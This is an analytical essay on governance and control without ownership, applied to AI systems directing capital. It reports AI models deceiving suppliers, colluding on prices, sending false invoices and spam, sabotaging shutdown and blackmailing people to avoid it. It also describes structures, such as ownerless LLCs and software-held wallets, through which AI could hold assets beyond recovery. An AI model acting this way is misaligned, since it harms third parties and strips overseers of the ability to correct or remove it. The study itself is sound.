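Critics usually say that bodies like the Foundation and the trust will do too little. These bodies depend on investors for money, on founders for leadership and on employees who own shares, all of whom gain from higher profits. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that the trust agreement could leave the trustees without practical power even if nobody intended it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

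Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that such guardians may instead do too much, because they answer to nobody and have no incentive to pursue the mission well. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the agreement with Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee. Several American states sold Unilever securities in response. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, so the directors had harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

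Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the announcement, according to Gioino, but much of the fall may have had other causes. Unilever lowered its profit-margin forecast in the same week as the announcement because of rising costs, and its shares fell again in January 2022 when it tried to buy GSK's consumer health business. The damage to the directors' own mission is better established.

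Fried and Reiter's other example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit directors fired Altman in November 2023, apparently in part over safety. Nearly all of its 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within a week. Most of the directors who had removed him left, and prominent safety researchers left later. Fried and Reiter count this as guardians doing too much. It seems at least as good an example of guardians being too weak, since directors with complete legal control could not make their decision last.

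Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with such a sharp conflict between guardians and investors, so any general conclusion is tentative. They distinguish these companies from Novo Nordisk and Hershey, whose nonprofit owners' missions fit well with investors' interests. The distinction is mostly fair, because a foundation that pays for research out of dividends wants large dividends. But abandoning the sale of Hershey cost its trust roughly $850 million, so an owner that shares investors' interest in profits does not always act on it.

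Before the public offering, Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic's arrangement safer for investors than OpenAI's because a supermajority of stockholders could dismiss the trustees. Fried expected the trustees to back down if investors strongly objected to their plans. If Mowshowitz is right about the new structure, the trustees now have more reason to worry about the founders and employees. That may restrain reckless trustees, but it gives outside investors little protection when the founders want to put the mission ahead of profit.

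Defenders see the controllers' lack of a stake in the profits as the purpose of the arrangement. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that trustees without a financial interest can balance the public's interests against those of stockholders. Anthropic's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." Fried and Reiter accept that guardians inside AI companies could benefit society, particularly because governments struggle to regulate a technology that changes so quickly. But they doubt that guardians at one or two companies would achieve much. If a company gives up a profitable but dangerous product and a rival sells it instead, the first company's shareholders lose money and the public may be no safer.

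## Defining control held by AI systems that own nothing

The trustees of a foundation get none of the profits of the company they control, but they could own shares themselves. An AI system cannot own anything, but it can decide how other people's money is used, for example by picking a fund's investments. *AI-directed capital* is money or assets whose use an AI system decides, in law or in practice, without owning them. Since an AI system never holds votes in its own name, anyone measuring its control has to look at who actually makes the decisions.

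### Four steps in a decision

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and monitoring the results and setting rewards accordingly. They call proposing and carrying out *decision management*, and approving and monitoring *decision control*.

Fama and Jensen asked why organizations such as large listed companies, mutual funds and charities survive when the people who run them bear little of the gains and losses. Their answer is that these organizations give decision management and decision control to different people. For example, a chief executive proposes and builds a factory, while the board approves the plan and judges the results. Where the same few people do all four things, as in a small family business, they usually also hold most of the claims on the profits.

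An AI system bears none of the gains and losses, so by this reasoning someone else should approve and monitor what it does. Approval matters most for defining control. A system that only makes suggestions has influence but no control right. A system has a control right over money if the money goes where its output directs unless a person intervenes.

Sometimes this authority is formal, because a contract or a company's rules give legal effect to the system's output. In other cases a person must approve every proposal but signs whatever the system produces, so the person has formal authority and the system has effective control. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole analyzed the same situation among human bosses and subordinates in 1997. A boss who knows too little to judge a proposal may do best to accept it, in which case the subordinate has in effect made the decision.

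A high approval rate does not prove that a manager is signing an AI system's proposals blindly, since the proposals may be good. The firm could check by slipping in some deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many the manager rejects. Even this test would not detect control over the agenda. If a system screens 500 companies and shows the manager five, the manager may choose carefully among them, but the system has already ruled out the other 495.

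Proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how investors should vote their shares, had effective control without ownership long before AI did. In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Brian Daly argued that these firms had gained power over companies "without having to buy a single share of stock." Daly directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management but was giving his own views. He said that many investment managers use an adviser's recommendations as their default votes. Managers can override the default, but that takes effort.

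### Who holds title

American law treats an algorithm as property. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) explains that an algorithm therefore can't own property or legally bind people to carry out its decisions. Only people and legal entities such as companies can do either, so one of them holds title to any capital that an AI directs.

However, software might be able to run a company that owns things. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes how to arrange this with a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form of company whose owners are called members:

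1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement that commits it to whatever actions the software determines.
3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment it needs to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves.

The LLC can still own property, sign contracts and sue, and no member remains to overrule the software. Outsiders can regulate the company, sue it or try to have it dissolved.

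The main dispute is over the last step. Matthew Scherer challenges Bayern's reading of the law in several pieces, including *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). As Bayern describes the objection, courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left. LoPucki also finds Bayern's reading of the statutes questionable.

Bayern replies that the founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and leave both. Each company would have a member, but no human would be in charge of either. LoPucki accepts that this version could work. An American corporation generally can't vote its own shares through a company it controls, but LLC statutes typically have no such rule. A founder could also keep human members but require so many consents for any change that, in practice, they could never overrule the software. Bayern adds that only one state has to allow these arrangements,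 because other states generally leave a company's internal governance to the state that chartered it. Reyes (2021) reports in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that several states have already changed their laws to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code.

Bayern seems to be right, at least that a determined founder could find a way. But most AI-directed capital doesn't require such an unusual arrangement. Bayern notes that an algorithm can direct some of an ordinary company's activities, much as a contract can.

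Under LoPucki's strict test, an algorithm controls a company only if it makes the decisions without human participation and its creator can no longer modify it. A trading program that its owner could rewrite but never does would fail this test. The test suits LoPucki's purpose, which is to warn about companies with no human controllers. He expects them to prosper first in crime, where it is an advantage that an algorithm can't be arrested. He also points out that American governments often can't tell who controls the companies they charter, which would make it very hard to count the ones run by software.

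Ownership of the AI system itself could also become unclear. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles, collects payments and meets its own obligations. The newsletter could keep running even if the record of its owner disappeared. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that when an AI agent creates new agents without being told to, nobody owns the new ones.

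Fagan thinks that old principles of property law can identify an owner for nearly every AI system. A system traceable to someone should belong to that person, along with what it produces. An untraceable system running on a cloud provider's servers should belong to the first person who gains decrypted access and takes custody. Governments or charities could pay bounties where capturing a system would otherwise cost more than it is worth. Fagan is partly concerned about tax, because an ownerless service that paid none could undercut services that did. If courts followed these proposals, the profits from an AI system would almost always belong to a person or a company, and the system's own share would still be zero.

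### A wedge with nothing to subtract

The usual measures of the wedge work poorly when the controller has no cash-flow rights. The ratio of control to cash-flow rights is undefined, and the difference equals control, so an AI system that decides how to cast 6% of a company's votes has a wedge of 6 percentage points. If each of Bayern's two LLCs owns all of the other, a dollar of dividends circulates between them forever without reaching a person, and the formula for symmetrical cross-holdings gives zero divided by zero.

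The larger loss is that the wedge no longer separates one controller from another by incentives. Much of the evidence on human controllers comes from comparing those who own a lot of their companies with those who own little. AI systems all own nothing, so they can differ only in how much they control. The natural replacement for the wedge is therefore a count of AI-directed capital, which could take the form

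D = Σ Vᵢ × dᵢ × rᵢ

where Vᵢ is the value of a pool of money, dᵢ is the fraction of the decisions about it that the AI system effectively makes, and rᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to take control back.

The discretion weight, d, depends on the system's instructions as well as human checks. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes AI representatives that act as delegates, copying the choices people would make, from those that act as trustees and use their own judgment about people's interests. A perfect delegate would have a d near zero even if it handled every transaction.

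The case for a revocation weight, r, comes from Fama and Jensen's account of mutual funds. Investors can withdraw their money on demand, and each withdrawal "deprives management of control over assets" without a vote or a takeover. One simple version of r is the fraction of the next year for which the AI system would keep control if it went wrong today. This includes the time people need to notice the problem and act, and r is 1 for money that nobody can take back.

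The choice of a year is arbitrary, and a system could lose all its control in an afternoon. Anyone who calculates D should therefore publish the unweighted figures too.

### An invented fund

A hypothetical fund has $1 billion of savers' money, with $300 million in shares that track an index, $500 million in shares that an AI system picks, and $200 million in a property venture. The venture's contract requires a year's notice to replace the AI system.

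| Step | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | The AI system suggests share trades and property deals within limits set by the board | The same |
| Approving | A manager approves each one | The manager catches 20% of deliberately flawed trades and 50% of flawed deals |
| Carrying out | The AI system places the orders | The same |
| Monitoring | A committee reviews the results every three months | The committee relies on reports that the AI system writes |

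On paper, the AI system has only decision management and people have all the decision control, as Fama and Jensen would want. But the test suggests that the system effectively decides 80% of the share trades and half of the property deals.

A problem that arises at a random time waits an average of one and a half months for the next committee meeting. If the committee then notices it and switches the system off at once, the revocation weight for the shares is 1.5/12, or 0.125. The property venture takes another year, so its weight is 1.

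| Part of the fund | Value | Discretion | Value × discretion | Revocation weight | AI-directed capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index shares | $300 million | 0 | $0 | 0.125 | $0 |
| Chosen shares | $500 million | 0.8 | $400 million | 0.125 | $50 million |
| Property venture | $200 million | 0.5 | $100 million | 1 | $100 million |
| Total | $1 billion | | $500 million | | $150 million |

The measure gives $150 million for this fund, though an advertisement might call it a billion-dollar AI fund. Two-thirds of the $150 million comes from the property venture, which has only a fifth of the fund's money. Monthly meetings would cut the figure for the chosen shares from $50 million to about $17 million but would not change the figure for the venture.

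The result also depends quite heavily on monitoring. If the AI system's reports hid its mistakes for a year, the chosen shares would also have a weight of 1, and the total would rise to $500 million.

The index shares count as zero here because the AI system can't choose them, but they still carry votes. If the system also decided those votes, it would have some control over the companies. It would be better to record that control separately, as a percentage of each company's votes, than to add it to D. Casting 1% of the votes in a $50 billion company is very different from directing $50 billion, or even $500 million.

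### Other measures

Nobody appears to have published a wedge index for AI systems. The closest thing is probably a set of measures in a RAND paper, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026). The paper proposes tracking how *decisive coalitions*, groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree, are distributed, how small the smallest ones are, and who belongs to them.

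Suppose five people on an investment committee decide by majority vote. Any three of them can settle a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If an AI system takes over one seat, only four of the ten are entirely human. With two AI seats, only one is. With three, none are, and the AI systems can outvote the people. The measure of size would not change, because the smallest coalition always has three members, but the measure of membership would show people's control declining from the first AI seat.

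Unlike D, this approach can describe decisions about things other than money, such as laws or military operations. But it gives a committee with $1 million the same weight as one with $1 billion. A simple count of seats would also miss the problem in the invented fund, where a human manager formally approves everything. Moon and Boudreaux do consider subtler routes to control, and list AI systems' influence over which options reach people as one of three ways human control can erode. They also recommend testing whether organizations could restore human decision-making if they had to, which is similar to the idea behind the revocation weight.

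Economic statistics are less helpful. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, collect indicators such as the $252.3 billion that companies invested in AI in 2024, but this investment is a poor measure of how much money AI systems direct. Gondauri and Batiashvili acknowledge that they do not directly measure full delegation to AI, and that comparable worldwide data on delegated tasks and human overrides do not exist. Without such data, nobody can estimate discretion weights for a whole economy.

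*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) uses "wedge" differently, to mean the gap between what people want and what an AI system chooses for them, such as when a shopping agent buys the wrong shoes. The size of this gap need not depend on how much money the AI system controls.

### How much AI systems direct today

Shareholder voting involves the largest sums. In January 2026, JPMorgan Chase's asset-management arm replaced proxy advisers with Proxy IQ, its own AI platform, for votes at American companies. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform will analyze data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers. The Wall Street Journal article quoted in Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* puts the unit's client assets at more than $7 trillion, while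 ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* gives over $4.5 trillion under management.

Neither figure estimates AI-directed capital, because both presumably include assets that carry no votes at American companies, and because the platform advises portfolio managers, who can disagree with it. The discretion weight depends on how carefully they check its recommendations. If each meeting had ten items and a manager spent ten minutes on each, the work would take 5,000 hours a year. JPMorgan could afford that, but the reason to use the platform is largely to save this work.

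The bank can also change or replace Proxy IQ at any time. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that JPMorgan has taken control of the voting machinery, which seems more accurate than saying that an AI system now controls it. The revocation weight should be low as long as the bank monitors how the platform votes.

In his speech, Daly encouraged investment managers to consider AI agents for this work, provided that people review the output. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026), he said that models able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment. In Fama and Jensen's terms, he accepted AI systems proposing votes but wanted people to keep approving them.

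*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes giving each investor in a fund an AI representative. Fund managers have tried letting investors choose a voting policy, but only 2% of those eligible in a Vanguard pilot did so. A language model would instead learn each investor's views and estimate the probability that the investor would support each shareholder proposal. The fund would then weight these probabilities by the size of each investment.

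Even a faithful delegate leaves some decisions to its designers. Suppose three investors have 40%, 35% and 25% of a fund, and their chances of supporting a proposal are 90%, 40% and 40%. Support weighted by their stakes is 60%, so a fund that votes with the majority votes yes. But Fulay and colleagues would also allow the fund to round each investor's probability to a yes or a no first, in which case support is 40% and the fund votes no. They hope that later models will predict how investors would vote if those investors had more time and knowledge. Such a model would be closer to a trustee. It would also be harder to check, because there would be no real vote to compare its prediction with.

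The evidence on portfolios comes mostly from tests. Shaw (2026), in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried*, reports that JPMorgan compared AI agents with the historical results of a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. The agents won every time, but the researchers could not rule out that they had in effect cheated. The test used past prices and put no client money at stake, so it adds nothing to AI-directed capital. Hadfield and Koh cite a more ambitious challenge, in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent would have very wide discretion over the $100,000, though its owner could probably close the account quickly.

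Payment accounts and cryptocurrency wallets could make control much harder to take back. In *The Agent Economy*, Minghui Xu (2026) writes that today's agents depend on a person who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. Xu proposes giving agents their own wallets so that they could earn money and pay for computing. Whoever has the key to a wallet can spend what is in it. If only the software had the key, a person with perfect legal title to the money might have no way to recover it, and the revocation weight would be close to 1. Xu does not estimate how much money agents hold this way. A reliable total would be hard to produce because a wallet's address does not show whether a person or a program has the key.

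## Whether the predictions hold for AI controllers

The version of the diversion model that covers trustees also applies to an AI system, whose share of the profits is zero. If λ is again the value to the controller of a diverted dollar, the fraction of profits diverted is

s = λ / k

If λ is zero, the system takes nothing, but like a trustee without a stake, it has no financial reason to run the company well.

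People who deploy AI systems try to supply that reason through training and instructions. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes the prompt for an AI shopkeeper, which begins "You are the owner of a vending machine" and includes an instruction to make profits. The model owned nothing. Let ω be the weight that a system places on a dollar of shareholders' profits because of its training and instructions. This weight replaces a human controller's ownership share, so diversion becomes (λ − ω)/k, or zero if ω exceeds λ. The same substitution in Bebchuk and colleagues' model of bad projects implies that the system will give up as much as (λ − ω)/ω dollars of company value to get one dollar for its other purpose. These formulas are a speculative extension of the two models, and nobody has fitted them to data.

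| Value of a diverted dollar (λ) | Weight on shareholders' profits (ω) | Profits diverted (k = 4) | Largest loss accepted for $1 towards the other purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None | None |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | None | None |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 5% | $1 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 8.75% | $7 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 10% | No limit |

A system with no stake can therefore behave like a sole owner or like a very bad trustee. The main prediction about human controllers, that a company is worth more when its controller has a larger share of the profits, can't be tested when every controller's share is zero. One could test whether value rises with ω, but ω is hard to observe, whereas a founder's 10% stake is on record. A system's prompt shows only what its operator asked for, and Hadfield and Koh point out that even though AI agents are optimizers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing."

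### Where a motive to divert could come from

Money and computing time are useful for almost any goal, so an AI system might value them even if it consumes nothing. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) tested something close to this in 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents that ran on GPT or DeepSeek models. The agents started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day, and dropped out when they reached zero. They could earn more by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but there were only three a day.

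In six of the worlds, the agents elected a leader who assigned the puzzles. In another six, the elected leader had no power and a program assigned the puzzles at random. Leaders with power gave themselves more of the work. The self-assignment measure was 0.43 higher in the GPT worlds and 0.15 higher in the DeepSeek worlds, and energy was distributed less equally in both. But under these leaders, fewer days passed with work unassigned, and the longest spell that any agent spent without work was shorter.

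This looks much like a controller taking private benefits while also managing competently. However, the agents kept the energy they earned, which gave them something like the cash-flow rights that a system directing a pension fund lacks. Four other worlds are more relevant because energy no longer affected survival in them. Transfers between agents fell to 1, from 41 in the matching worlds, but the agents still contested 89 elections and made 36 promises about who would get work. They competed for control of something they did not need to consume, perhaps because they were imitating human politics or treated the puzzles as the point of the exercise.

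Flawed training is a second possible source. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes shops that Claude models ran in the company's offices with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents. In the first phase, employees talked the AI shopkeeper, named Claudius, into selling goods at a loss, and Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools and added an AI chief executive to impose discipline.

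Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive tripled refunds and doubled store credits, each of which meant losing the full price of an item. It refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. The shops mostly stopped losing money, though Anthropic thinks this may have been despite the chief executive.

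Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the AI models to be helpful. In the formal model's terms, λ was positive for money that went to customers. Nobody had to bribe the shopkeeper, and it kept nothing for itself, but the owner still lost the money. The chief executive was also a poor check on the shopkeeper because both ran on the same AI model and had similar blind spots. Fama and Jensen's advice to separate proposing from approving presumably works only if the two parties make different mistakes.

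### When the wedge belongs to the developer

A system could also divert money because its developer or operator built it to. Suppose a shopping agent can buy an item for $100 from one seller or $104 from another, and the second seller pays the agent's developer a 5% commission. Choosing the second seller costs the shopper $4 more and earns the developer $5.20. The developer decides how the shopper's money is spent and bears none of the loss, so the wedge belongs to the developer. The AI system is only a link in the chain of control, like the middle company in a pyramid.

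The usual predictions need little adjustment for AI controllers. Families with business groups have a reason to move money towards the companies in which they own the most, and the developer of an AI agent has the same reason to steer customers towards businesses that pay it or that it owns. Measuring each agent separately would be a mistake, though, because a million copies of one shopping agent, each with a small budget, could amount to a single controller with a very large budget.

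Hadfield and Koh explain why this could hurt people who don't use the agents. Agents' unrelated mistakes largely cancel out across a big market, but if the agents all lean towards the same marketplace, prices stop reflecting what people want. A developer might also sell competing companies agents that happen to be good at keeping prices high together.

The experimental evidence on this point is old. Phelps and Ranson found in 2023 that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the shopper's objectives in a simple online shopping task. The conflict came from values the models had acquired in training, and no seller was paying for favorable treatment. The experiment shows that a user's instructions don't fully determine ω, but it doesn't show how far a developer would compromise the user's interests for a commission.

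### Effort and skill

A human controller without a stake may also be lazy. Employers usually deal with this through pay. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates this with a gold mine. The employer can't see how hard a miner works, but hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one in three to two in three. A find is worth $2,000 and a failure $500. With a fixed wage, the miner doesn't work hard, and the employer expects to make $1,000. With a $100 bonus for finding gold, the miner works hard, and the employer expects to make about $1,433.

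A bonus is no use to an AI system, but Hadfield and Koh suggest that it may not need one. Most people dislike work, but developers can, at least in principle, design an AI system's rewards so that it has no reason to shirk. If Hadfield and Koh are right, the prediction of low effort fails for AI controllers even though they own nothing.

The evidence is mixed. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports on a 72-hour experiment that gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each, with instructions to make as much money as possible. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of that time, and one, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Together they earned nothing and cost nearly $3,200, including about $2,800 to run the models. The sleeping resembles shirking, but an agent waiting for replies may have little to do, and keeping it awake costs money.

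Other AI-run businesses have also lost money:

- A Gemini-based agent opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. By mid-May it had spent over $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Its purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.
- An agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit from a shop in San Francisco, as KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September account of a store with no customers that was losing money fast.
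- In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up and run their own businesses. One that prints funeral programs had made two sales and lost $503.

None of this is good evidence about the wedge. Andon Labs says the agent made the café's odd purchases because it forgot what it had already ordered after old messages dropped out of its working memory. An owner who forgot past orders would waste money too. Many cafés run by people also lose money in their first month, and nobody opened a second café with a human manager for comparison.

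Simulations allow fairer comparisons, because researchers can run the same business many times. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reports that in the original vending-machine simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it lost track of orders or got stuck in a loop. The newer version starts each model with $500 and scores it on its bank balance after a simulated year.

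| Model | Average final balance | Share of what a strong human strategy might earn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

These results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times as much as the best model. None of the models had a claim on the profits, so differences in ownership can't explain why one made 68% more than another. They could differ in skill or in how much weight they place on profit, and we can't tell which from their bank balances. A better test would give one model the same business repeatedly and change only what it is told about who receives the profits.

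### Profits at other people's expense

Some systems did pursue profit energetically, and they harmed outsiders in doing so. The three newest models in Andon Labs' September tests all deceived their simulated suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms the supplier had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments and wrote this down as a policy.

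The models in that test did not collude with each other, but slightly older ones had. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating prices when they ran competing vending machines on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Bottleneck Labs tested models outside a simulation, with real money and real email addresses. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it switched to sending invoices, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The experimenters voided the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam.

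Losses may make AI controllers more likely to cause harm. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. Financial pressure changed which tools the agents chose, and the tools that could relieve it were often harmful, such as dark-web markets. A human controller with a large stake might be tempted in the same way, since the stake gives them an incentive to make money but not to make it honestly.

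Most research on the wedge measures losses to minority shareholders, so it would miss this kind of harm. A company whose AI system cheats suppliers might have a high Tobin's q, at least until the suppliers sue. Raising ω protects shareholders from the controller, but it doesn't protect anyone else from the company.

### Law and removal

Stronger legal protection should reduce diversion by AI systems, as it does for families, if it raises the cost of diversion. But the threat of a lawsuit deters the people behind a system more than the system itself. For the system, k depends mostly on practical controls. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was making its shopkeeper follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before answering a customer. It also never gave the shopkeeper direct access to payments for supplies, so a person had to approve each purchase.

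Extra votes matter to a human controller mainly because they make removal less likely. The operators of these AI-run businesses could generally intervene at any time. When the shopkeeper mistook a vote on its chief executive's name for an election and announced that an employee had won the job, Anthropic's staff took back control. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a system that is hard to replace.

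Some evidence suggests that an AI system might resist replacement even when it has no profits to lose. Hadfield and Koh cite 2025 tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and a Claude model tended to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. This resembles a controlling family turning down a good offer for its company. But the researchers set up these situations to look for such behavior, so the tests show that it can happen but not how often it would.

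The prediction about investors' returns can't be tested until there are enough listed companies under AI control to compare. The same is true of the prediction that wedges do the least harm under founders with strong reputations. Reputation may work differently when thousands of companies use the same model, because one company's bad experience would be evidence about all of them.

### Would smarter agents take more?

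In economics, *agency rents* are the extra gains that agents make because nobody can fully observe their work. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a future in which automated systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profit or few complaints, until those goals no longer match what people want. Some systems also seek influence. An automated corporation might eventually "just take the money and run."

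In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replied that this does not fit what economists know about agents. Research has found that agency problems get worse when actions are hidden, results are noisy, or agents can easily coordinate, but has not found that smarter agents make them worse. Most models assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in them are usually modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers, and doubts that the child would be better off with stupid ones. He expects rents to grow roughly in proportion to the value that agents create, which would leave people better off overall.

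Christiano thinks ordinary rents would be enough for his scenario if AI systems could save them. Suppose people own $100 of capital that earns 5% a year, and AI systems keep a tenth of the return. People spend the remaining $4.50 each year, while the AI systems reinvest their 50 cents at the same 5%. After about 49 years the AI systems hold as much capital as the people do, even though nobody's income has fallen. Models of agency rents predict how much the AI systems keep each year, but not what they will do with the capital they accumulate.

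Hanson's evidence also comes from models whose assumptions exclude some of what people fear about very capable AI. In most of them, the employer knows every action the agent could take, and courts enforce whatever contract the two sign. The fear is largely that the AI will do something its owner never thought of, or that courts won't be able to stop it. Few models have an agent who is cleverer than the employer. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that those that exist do not show huge added rents, though he agreed that this research usually leaves out norms and laws.

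Hanson seems right that intelligence alone is no reason to expect large rents, and the child monarch is a good example of why. But some child monarchs have lost their thrones to their advisers, and we can't use a model that assumes enforceable contracts to estimate how likely that is. A weak point of the 49-year example is that the AI systems must be able to keep money that legally belongs to someone else.

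### Losing influence without theft

People could lose control of the economy even if λ were zero everywhere. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy serves people mostly because it depends on their labor and spending. Pay for labor has made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI systems replace most workers, companies will have less reason to care what people want, and people will have less money to influence what companies produce.

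This can happen without any individual system misbehaving. Suppose one fund has a person approve every investment and another lets an AI system decide. If the second earns more, savers will move their money to it, and the first will have to drop its approvals or close. Each saver makes a sensible choice, and each AI system does exactly what its fund asks. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

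"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. In the first, people remain rich through shares or government payments but make fewer and fewer decisions. In the second, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The first is close to an economy-wide wedge, in which people keep the cash-flow rights and AI systems have the control rights.

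In a model by Ely and Szentes (2023), which Hadfield and Koh describe, machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers can't perfectly distinguish ordinary machines from ones that copy themselves faster, the fast copiers spread until machines make only more machines and human consumption falls to zero. The model is simple, and the result depends on nobody finding a way to identify and remove the fast copiers.

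Kulveit and colleagues' argument is harder to dismiss because it requires only ordinary competition. Its weakest step is probably from delegating decisions to losing the ability to take them back. Shareholders who still own the companies could vote to restore human approval, and governments could require it of every company at once, which would remove the competitive penalty. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture against such rules. Human-run companies have often done this, including some of the family groups with the widest wedges, but governments have also broken up such groups, as the United States did with its pyramids.
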